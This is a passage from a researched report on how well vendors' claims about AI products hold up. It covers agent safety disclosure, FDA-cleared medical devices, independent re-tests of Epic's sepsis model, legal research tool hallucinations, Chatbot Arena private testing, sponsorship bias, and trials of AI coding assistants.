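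The 4 per cent is only a rough measure of how much companies study their products in use. The search selected papers by topic, so a laboratory test of hallucinations counts even if no customer took part. The medical category relied on words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could miss a field study whose abstract mentioned only doctors and patients. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models and that contain much of their testing.

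Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to estimate how many papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with AI after deployment. The estimate was roughly 15 to 35 per cent, with little difference between companies and universities. Vendors' incentives alone cannot explain the shortage, since universities have it too. Strauss and colleagues attribute the universities' shortage to a lack of access, because the companies hold the usage logs.

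Companies may study those logs without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues note signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. A review of publications cannot show whether the research stopped or continued unpublished.

### Agents

Reviews of products are the most useful to a buyer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as filling in web forms or updating customer records. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public documents, as of 31 December 2025.

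The review found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. It found no information about third-party testing for 23, and could document such testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Only four agents had a system card for the agent itself and not just for the underlying model.

HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build agents for sales and customer service, is an example of how little a buyer may learn from what a developer publishes. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot publishes a list of its compliance certificates. The security firm PacketLabs also carried out a penetration test, an attempt to break into the system. But Staufer and colleagues found no account of the test's method or results, so customers can't tell whether the attempt succeeded.

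*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the index, reported that developers gave plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about safety. In the new edition, developers of nine of the 30 agents reported scores on capability benchmarks, and developers of five disclosed internal safety results. Most developers published neither, which suggests that they mainly offer descriptions of their agents rather than test results. The two editions used different rules for including agents, so comparing them does not reveal whether reporting has improved.

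Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The researchers may have missed tests of some of the others, although a company with good results could easily have pointed them out. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as law, and its criteria favour large companies and popular products. A city can therefore learn little from it about a small vendor's tool for housing benefits.

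### Medical devices

Medical regulators list the products they authorise, so researchers can count those with no published evidence as well as those with some. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

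Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. In 28 of them, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate for the patient's health. Makers seldom need to measure patients' health directly, because most of these devices reach the market by a route that requires them to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

The paper's title overstates what its method can show. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials by following links on the FDA's summary pages. If a hospital ran a trial after the device went on sale and the FDA's page did not link to it, the trial would be missing from the 34. The search found three devices with a patient-outcome trial, but the true number may be higher.

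Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched more widely for papers on 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe. They searched by product and vendor name in a medical database, a product register and the vendors' websites. By March 2023, 66 per cent of the products had at least one peer-reviewed paper. By contrast, Abulibdeh and colleagues found a registered trial for 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices on the FDA's list. The reviews cover different markets and dates, but most of the difference probably comes from what they counted. Only the European count includes papers on how accurately a product reads old scans.

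The European figure also falls, to 31 per cent, when it includes only products with a paper on something beyond technical performance and accuracy, such as whether the software changed radiologists' diagnoses, patients' treatment or health, or the cost of care. Of the 421 papers that Antonissen and colleagues added to a 2020 review, 45 per cent were independent of the vendor, judging by their authors, funding and declared interests.

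Evidence builds up while a product is on sale. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with at least one paper rose from 39 per cent in 2020 to 81 per cent in 2023. Hospitals that bought early therefore had much less published evidence to consult than those that waited. Antonissen and colleagues mention two large studies of AI in breast-cancer screening, MASAI and PRAIM, that came out after their search ended, so their figures understate the evidence now available.

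A lack of public evidence is especially hard to interpret in this field. European law requires makers to produce clinical evidence before certification, but does not make that evidence public. A product with no published papers may therefore have test results that the certifying body has read but hospitals cannot see. In the United States, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, distinguish devices that had no study from those for which the information was missing. Of 903 devices, 505 had a clinical performance study, 218 had none, and 180 lacked the information. The share without a study is therefore between 24 per cent, if all 180 had one, and 44 per cent, if none did.

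Public documentation is even sparser for AI products sold to vets. In *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (2026), David Brundage of the University of Wisconsin-Madison scored the public documents for 71 of these products against a 25-point list covering data, validation, safety and usability. The average score was 6.4 per cent. The scores don't count test results that vendors send to customers on request, but a vet comparing products online would not see those results either.

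Fuller documents still would not show whether the figures in them are accurate. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examines the package inserts of products approved by Japan's medical regulator. The reviewers could not verify the performance figures because they did not have the raw data from the clinical studies behind the inserts. If an insert gives a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning that the software finds nine in ten true cases, a reader can check whether the insert also describes the patients and the scanners. But somebody has to run the software on a particular hospital's scans to find out whether it catches nine in ten cases there.

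## Independent re-tests and pooled comparisons with vendors' figures

External validation means testing a model on data from a place or period that its developers did not use to build it. Hospitals have done this many times with the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system for their patients. Its maker had already measured its accuracy, so readers can compare the maker's results with the hospitals'.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

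Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. Several times an hour, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 based on each patient's record. If the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, the software alerts staff.

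The usual measure of a sepsis prediction model is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic's internal documents and its work with other health systems put its model's AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

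In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's model. Across 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, the model had an AUROC of 0.63. The hospital's alert threshold was within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
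| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12 per cent) involved sepsis. The rate across all stays at this hospital was 6.6 per cent, and it was still 5.4 per cent among stays without an alert.

Even a correct alert is useful only if staff have not already noticed the problem. Of the 843 patients the model caught, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic cited the same figure in its defence, saying that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Whether that justifies 6,971 alerts depends on how long each one takes to check and whether staff would keep checking them as they tired.

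Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. This is a fair point about false alarms, since a higher threshold would reduce them, though it would also miss more cases. The objection does not explain the AUROC, because that depends on how the model ranks patients, and changing the threshold does not change the ranking.

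### When sepsis begins

Singh attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used a definition based largely on the patient's condition, which was closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

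Suppose a patient meets the medical criteria at noon, but the doctors do not notice until six in the evening, when they order antibiotics. If the model's score jumps at four, the alert is two hours early by Epic's definition, even though it comes four hours after the patient met the criteria. If nobody ever recognises the sepsis, the patient may never get the billing code, and then the missed case does not count against the model. Epic had measured how well the model anticipated what doctors would do, but a hospital buys an alert to find the patients its doctors are missing. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

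Doctors can also act before a patient meets the formal criteria, and then the model's score may just reflect their suspicions. The first version used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics, the score may rise at three, and if the patient meets the criteria at five, the alert looks like a two-hour warning.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters by changing only which of the model's predictions counted. They used the same version of the model on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, and took orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs of treatment.

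| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row is above Epic's own range and the bottom row is slightly worse than guessing, though both are for the same software at the same hospital. The bottom row is the most relevant to a doctor, because in 85 per cent of the sepsis cases some sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspects some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

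Losing the clues that doctors leave in the record probably accounts for only part of the fall in the Epic model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. The record contains less information earlier in a stay, so prediction is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. On a rough reading, 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from earlier prediction and the remaining 0.06 from losing the doctors' clues.

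### The pooled result and the second version

Michigan's result might not have been typical, so researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, pooled the published external validations of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). They found 22 studies covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, close to Michigan's 0.63. The other four tools scored from 0.62 for predicting missed appointments to 0.79 for predicting patient deterioration.

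The average for every tool was below the figure Epic had reported. For three of the five, including the sepsis model, it was also below Epic's confidence interval, the range of values that were plausible given Epic's own data. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that four health systems had since independently validated its current sepsis model.

Epic has a good case here because it released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. This version uses a more flexible statistical method, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic also developed it using the Sepsis-3 definition, a research standard that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction.

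Three teams at American hospitals published re-tests of the second version in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues), the study Epic mentioned, covered 227,091 hospital encounters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues) covered 198,494, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues) covered 31,951.

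| Re-test | Where | Trained on local records | AUROC per stay | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Four health systems | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (sepsis within 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | Mass General Brigham | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (within 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Tufts Medicine | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (within 8 hours) |

Epic's figures held up when measured per hospital stay. Wong and colleagues give the vendor's range as 0.83 to 0.86, and Dutta and colleagues as 0.84 to 0.88. Wong and colleagues got their range from two Epic employees in an online meeting, and Epic shares its full account of the model's development only with customers. A hospital still choosing its software could not have looked up either range.

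The second version also depends much less on what doctors have already noticed. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found almost no loss when they cut off the predictions at blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but the Sepsis-3 figure fell to 0.75 with a cutoff at the first lactate order.

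A hospital can still expect less from the model than an AUROC of 0.89 suggests, partly because the test left out some patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, which excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The researchers set the model's threshold at each health system to catch 60 per cent of the remaining cases. At Michigan, which lost 30 per cent, that is about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases, if the model gave no useful warning for the excluded patients.

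Another reason is that many of the comparisons are easy. At Mass General Brigham, 68 per cent of the encounters were emergency department visits by people who then went home, very few of whom had sepsis. It is easy to rank a patient with sepsis above someone with a sprained wrist. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

The result also depended on the definition of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, Dutta and colleagues got 0.94 with the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition, so a vendor could honestly advertise any of the three figures.

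The largest discrepancy is in the last row of the table. To calculate a per-stay figure, Tuttle and colleagues used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score over the whole stay. The model had little time to raise false alarms about patients without sepsis, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis. The figure also left out false alarms raised days before a patient developed sepsis.

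Tuttle and colleagues then checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly prediction. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Their hourly method is stricter than Wong and colleagues', and their hospitals had not trained the model on local records, so 0.62 may be a low estimate for a hospital that has. But it better reflects the experience of a nurse, who deals with alerts one at a time.

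Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to avoid overloading staff, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. Vendors could not have reported this effect in advance because it depends on settings that each hospital chooses.

### Patients, versions and the appeal of a failure

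A re-test can come out below the vendor's figure for reasons unrelated to who ran it, such as sicker patients. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, where the first version of the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. Michigan's hospital is a large academic one, the kind that attracts such patients. Dutta and colleagues cite another health system that found an AUROC of 0.83 for the first version, at the top of Epic's range.

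Differences between patients explain some of the variation between hospitals, but they cannot explain the results of Kamran and colleagues, who obtained AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.47 for the same patients. This explanation also doesn't help a buyer, who cannot tell from the vendor's range which end to expect.

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the first scored between 0.65 and 0.84, below the second at every site. It would therefore be unfair to judge Epic's current product by tests of the first version, but Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using that version. The difference between versions also does not explain why Epic's original figures for the first were higher than most hospitals found.

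A preference for publishing failures is harder to rule out. A report that a famous product does not work is likely to attract more attention than a report that it works as described, and the Northwell team could pool only published results. But Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both published results in line with Epic's, and ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports on a favourable study of the model in a medical journal.

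Suppose the true average for the first version was 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range, and the unpublished tests averaged 0.83, the top. For selective publication alone to bring the published average down to 0.65, there would need to be about three unpublished tests for every two published, if all counted equally. That isn't impossible, since most hospitals never publish anything about their software, but it would take a strong preference for publishing poor results. A weaker preference could still account for part of the gap.

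### A children's model and Duke's Sepsis Watch

A product can still be useful when its accuracy is lower than the vendor reported. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined another vendor-built sepsis model in two pediatric emergency departments. The researchers measured its accuracy as staff would experience it, accounting for the alert threshold and the timing of each alert, and found it well below the vendor's figures.

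Yet after the alert went live, children with sepsis got their first intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. They got their first antibiotics about ten minutes sooner, though that result was borderline. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6 to 4 per cent of cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study compared outcomes before and after the launch, so other changes in the hospital may have contributed. The alert also prompted staff to gather and discuss the child, which may have helped even with a mediocre score behind the alert.

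Sepsis Watch, which Duke University developed and has used since 2018, appears to be a clear success. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments run by Summa Health in Ohio, hundreds of miles from the hospital whose records were used to train the system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960.

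This validation was external but not independent. In the terms used for the benefits tool's pilot, it was a first-party evaluation carried out at another organization's site. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, lists 15 authors, of whom 11 worked at Duke, three at a company called Cohere Med and only one at Summa Health. One of the Duke authors also declared having written software licensed to Cohere Med.

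The result may well be right, because new patients in a new state are a hard test for any model and the team reported each department separately. But the developers still made the choices that mattered so much for Epic's model. They counted a case as sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a blood culture, and they left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving. The comparison figure is also uncertain, since the preprint gives the model's original AUROC as 0.882 or 0.943 in one place, depending on the test period, and as 0.83 in another. Sepsis Watch improved at all four Ohio sites compared with 0.83, but got worse at three of them compared with 0.943.

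### Legal research tools and a detector of AI text

Law firms have a particular reason to care about false answers because courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers, sell research tools that search the publishers' own databases before answering, and both companies advertised these tools as avoiding the problem. LexisNexis promised linked citations that were "hallucination-free".

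Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested the claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, which appeared in a law journal in 2025. They wrote about 200 questions, registered their plan before running the test, and marked the answers by hand. Some questions were ordinary legal research. Others covered points on which courts disagreed or the law had recently changed, and some contained a deliberate mistake to see whether the tool would correct it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it.

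LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about one question in six. Thomson Reuters's main case-law tool, in Westlaw, hallucinated on about one in three. GPT-4, a general chatbot model with no legal database, hallucinated on more than 40 per cent of the same questions. So the databases reduced hallucinations, as the publishers had said, but fell far short of eliminating them.

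LexisNexis answered that its promise covered only the linked citations, which do lead to real documents. Both that and the Stanford result can be true, because a link may lead to a genuine judgment that does not contain what the tool attributes to it. A lawyer who relies on such a citation is in nearly as much trouble as one who cites a case that does not exist. As with sepsis, the dispute is largely about the definition, and the vendor's definition made the product look better.

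Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which it said was the wrong product for many of the questions. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool did worse. The company also said that its own tests showed about 90 per cent accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the Stanford questions were not typical.

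The second objection is partly right, because a set of questions with traps in it will produce more errors than a normal day's work. Nobody should read one in three as the error rate in a law office. But the company used its own questions and its own marking to get the 90 per cent figure, so outsiders cannot check it. The Stanford team ran its tests in 2024, and both publishers have changed their products since.

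In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found the tool only 53 per cent accurate on general text, barely better than chance. According to the agency, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, but Workado sold the tool to people who wanted to check blog posts and other everyday material.

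Workado settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. The settlement bars it from making claims about a product's accuracy without reliable evidence. Customers could have discovered the problem by running a few dozen texts of known origin through the detector, but people normally use a detector when they don't know who wrote a text, so they can't tell when it is wrong.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

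A leaderboard run by an outsider should be more reliable than a vendor's own tests, because the vendor neither writes the questions nor marks the answers. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known such leaderboard, users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs it, turns the votes into a score for each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that LMArena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies' scores differed by 17 points, and several other companies' models ranked between them.

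If the 17-point difference is typical of identical models, each score has a random error of about 15 points. By the best-of-many calculation, the top score among 27 equally good versions would then be about 30 points too high through luck alone. This is only a rough estimate because it rests on a single pair of models.

The researchers also found that companies with more models on the site gain an advantage unrelated to luck, because they collect more of its users' questions and votes and can train on them. In an experiment, adding this kind of data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, without improving its general knowledge.

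LMArena disputed much of this. It said that private testing was open to every developer, that those who submitted more models naturally got more tests, and that the paper's simulations exaggerated the benefit. It also argued that the effect of any early luck disappears as models collect more votes after release. LMArena is largely right about luck, since new votes on the published version retest a score that may have been overstated. But new votes cannot remove an advantage gained by training on the site's own questions, and they don't help if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was a version customised for conversation, and the version that the public could download ranked far lower when LMArena later added it.

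Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, so they had a motive to criticise it, as LMArena had to defend it. The test with identical copies deserves more weight than either side's simulations, because anyone with access to the site could repeat it.

### Who paid for the study

Each of these cases concerns one product or one website, and people tend to remember the scandals. Pooled comparisons of sponsored and independent studies guard against this bias by counting every study that meets set criteria. Nobody has published a comparison for AI products in general that matches the scale of the best ones in other fields, so the strongest evidence comes from medicine and education.

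Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues compared drug and device studies for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. Their 2017 update, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, drew on 75 papers that each compared many studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would be.

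The gap was slightly wider for conclusions, which were 1.34 times as likely to favour the product in sponsored studies. Those conclusions were also less likely to agree with the studies' own results. The evidence on side effects was too sparse to show a difference either way.

Poor technique does not seem to be the cause. Lundh and colleagues compared the studies on the usual measures of quality, such as whether the researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly, and the sponsored ones were about as good. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors unaware of who gets which treatment. The cause may instead be choices that such measures tend to miss, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of the old one, or never publishing a disappointing trial. Another possible explanation is innocent. Companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have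 good reason to expect success, in which case their products really would do better on average.

Wolf, Morrison and colleagues examined that explanation for school programmes in *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (2020). They used studies that had met the quality standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research. Evaluations that a programme's developer had carried out or commissioned found an average gain of about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly twice the average in independent evaluations. A gain of 0.3 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, while half that gain moves the pupil to about the 56th.

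The quality standards rule out the weakest study designs on both sides, and the researchers also adjusted for other differences between the studies. They found that the gap was not explained by developers evaluating better programmes. A developer may still have given the schools in its own study more help than an ordinary customer would get, or chosen a test close to what the programme teaches. It may also have commissioned several evaluations and released only the flattering ones, which a quality check of the released studies would not reveal.

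## Trials and field studies of AI products in use

Randomised trials measure what difference a product makes, whereas re-tests such as those of the Epic Sepsis Model measure how often it is right. Researchers randomly choose who gets the product, or which tasks people do with it, and compare the results with and without it. On average, the two groups will be alike in every other respect, including ones that nobody recorded.

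The benefits office could have a computer randomly choose half of the incoming letters for caseworkers to answer with the tool. Caseworkers would answer the rest themselves, and the office would count the wrong payments and missed deadlines in each half. If the office compared this year's errors with last year's instead, it might credit the tool with an improvement that came from simpler rent rules. Comparing caseworkers who like the tool with those who avoid it could mislead too, because those who like it may already have been more careful. The trial's results would also reflect how caseworkers use the tool, such as whether they correct its mistakes or stop reading its drafts.

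### Two trials of coding assistants

Researchers have run more trials and field studies of coding tools than of most AI products, with results ranging from a large gain in productivity to a loss. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported the best-known gain. It tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, so this was a first-party evaluation.

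In May and June 2022, researchers testing Copilot hired 95 programmers through a freelancing site and asked each to write a simple web server as fast as possible. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Twelve automatic checks, which the programmers could see, determined when the work was done. Thirty-five programmers with Copilot and 35 without it finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without took 161, a saving of 55.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 21 to 89).

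Peng and colleagues assigned the programmers at random, so their result is good evidence about that task, but the task suited the product. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles a great deal of code in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study large shared projects or code quality.

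Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a trial with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers first listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, that took about two hours each. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. Listing the tasks first prevented developers from appearing more productive with AI by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude models from early 2025.

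Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected to save 24 per cent of their time, and after the trial they still believed they had saved 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent. In the Copilot trial, the programmers underestimated the gain, guessing 35 per cent when the measured figure was 55.8 per cent. User surveys are therefore a poor way for a vendor to measure time saved, even if every user answers honestly.

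The METR developers knew their code so well that an assistant had less to add, and they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The study also relied on only 16 people, who reported their own working times. Average times differed by 34 per cent before the researchers adjusted for the AI tasks having looked slightly harder from the start, and by 19 per cent afterwards. The confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from 2 to 39 per cent.

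A third set of trials covers ordinary employees. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, in which a random subset of 4,867 developers received an assistant that completes code. Developers who used it finished 26 per cent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so an increase of anywhere from about 6 to 46 per cent is plausible. Less experienced developers gained more, as in the Copilot trial.

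### When developers refuse to work without the tool

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and met a problem that will affect trials of any popular product. METR (2026) reports in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who joined said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

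Suppose a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on eight of them and 80 per cent on the other two. The average saving is 24 per cent. If the developer keeps the last two out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10 per cent. The trial can still assign the other eight jobs at random, but they are no longer typical of the developer's work.

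The second trial had data from 57 developers on more than 800 jobs. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and they now took 18 per cent less time with AI (the interval runs from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 newcomers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks the true saving is probably larger but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and could not say how long a job had taken.

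The same selection may have somewhat affected the first trial. One participant described, in the LessWrong forum post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, holding back jobs that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

Each of METR's proposed remedies has a drawback. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials would persuade more people to comply. Setting everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing their own, but the tasks would be artificial, like those in the Copilot trial. Assigning each developer to work with or without AI on every task would keep them from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse, and the comparison would be less precise.

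Surveys avoid the refusals but depend on people's guesses. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

### From code to released software

Where a trial is impractical, researchers can follow people as they start using a tool. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months. The company supplied the data but took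 no part in the analysis.

Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after taking up AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They attribute a gain of about 46 per cent to AI at April 2026 usage levels. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so they cannot tell how much of it came from AI.

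The size of the gain is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Heavy users' output roughly tripled while light users' did not rise, but this may be because productive people use AI more. The average adopter gained 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022. The gain in older repositories was 12 per cent and could be due to chance, which fits METR's result for mature projects.

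The company's chosen measure did not capture a decline in human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. There could still be slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair in two years' time.

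*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined whether the extra code produced with AI tools becomes software that people use. The study matched more than 100,000 users of GitHub, the code-hosting site, who had taken up AI tools with similar users from the same week a year earlier. With the full range of tools, including agents that work alone, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes to a project), worked on 50 per cent more projects and put out 30 per cent more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

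Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review code, test it and decide what to release, and more code does little to make up for a shortage of those people. Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, and here the estimate is 0.25, which is low. If code X and human effort H matter equally (an assumption made here for simplicity) and both start at 1, output at one stage of production is

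Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent. The gain shrinks again at each later stage where people have to do part of the work.

Demirer and colleagues did not randomise who used the tools, so their results could partly reflect developers adopting a tool just as they start a busy project. To address this, they matched users on recent activity and checked that new tools without AI did not produce the same pattern. They could not see most private company software, and new apps may need longer than three months to find users.

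| Study | Who took part | Work | Outcome | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | One small web server | Time to finish | 55.8% less |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced open-source developers | Their own jobs | Time to finish | 19% more |
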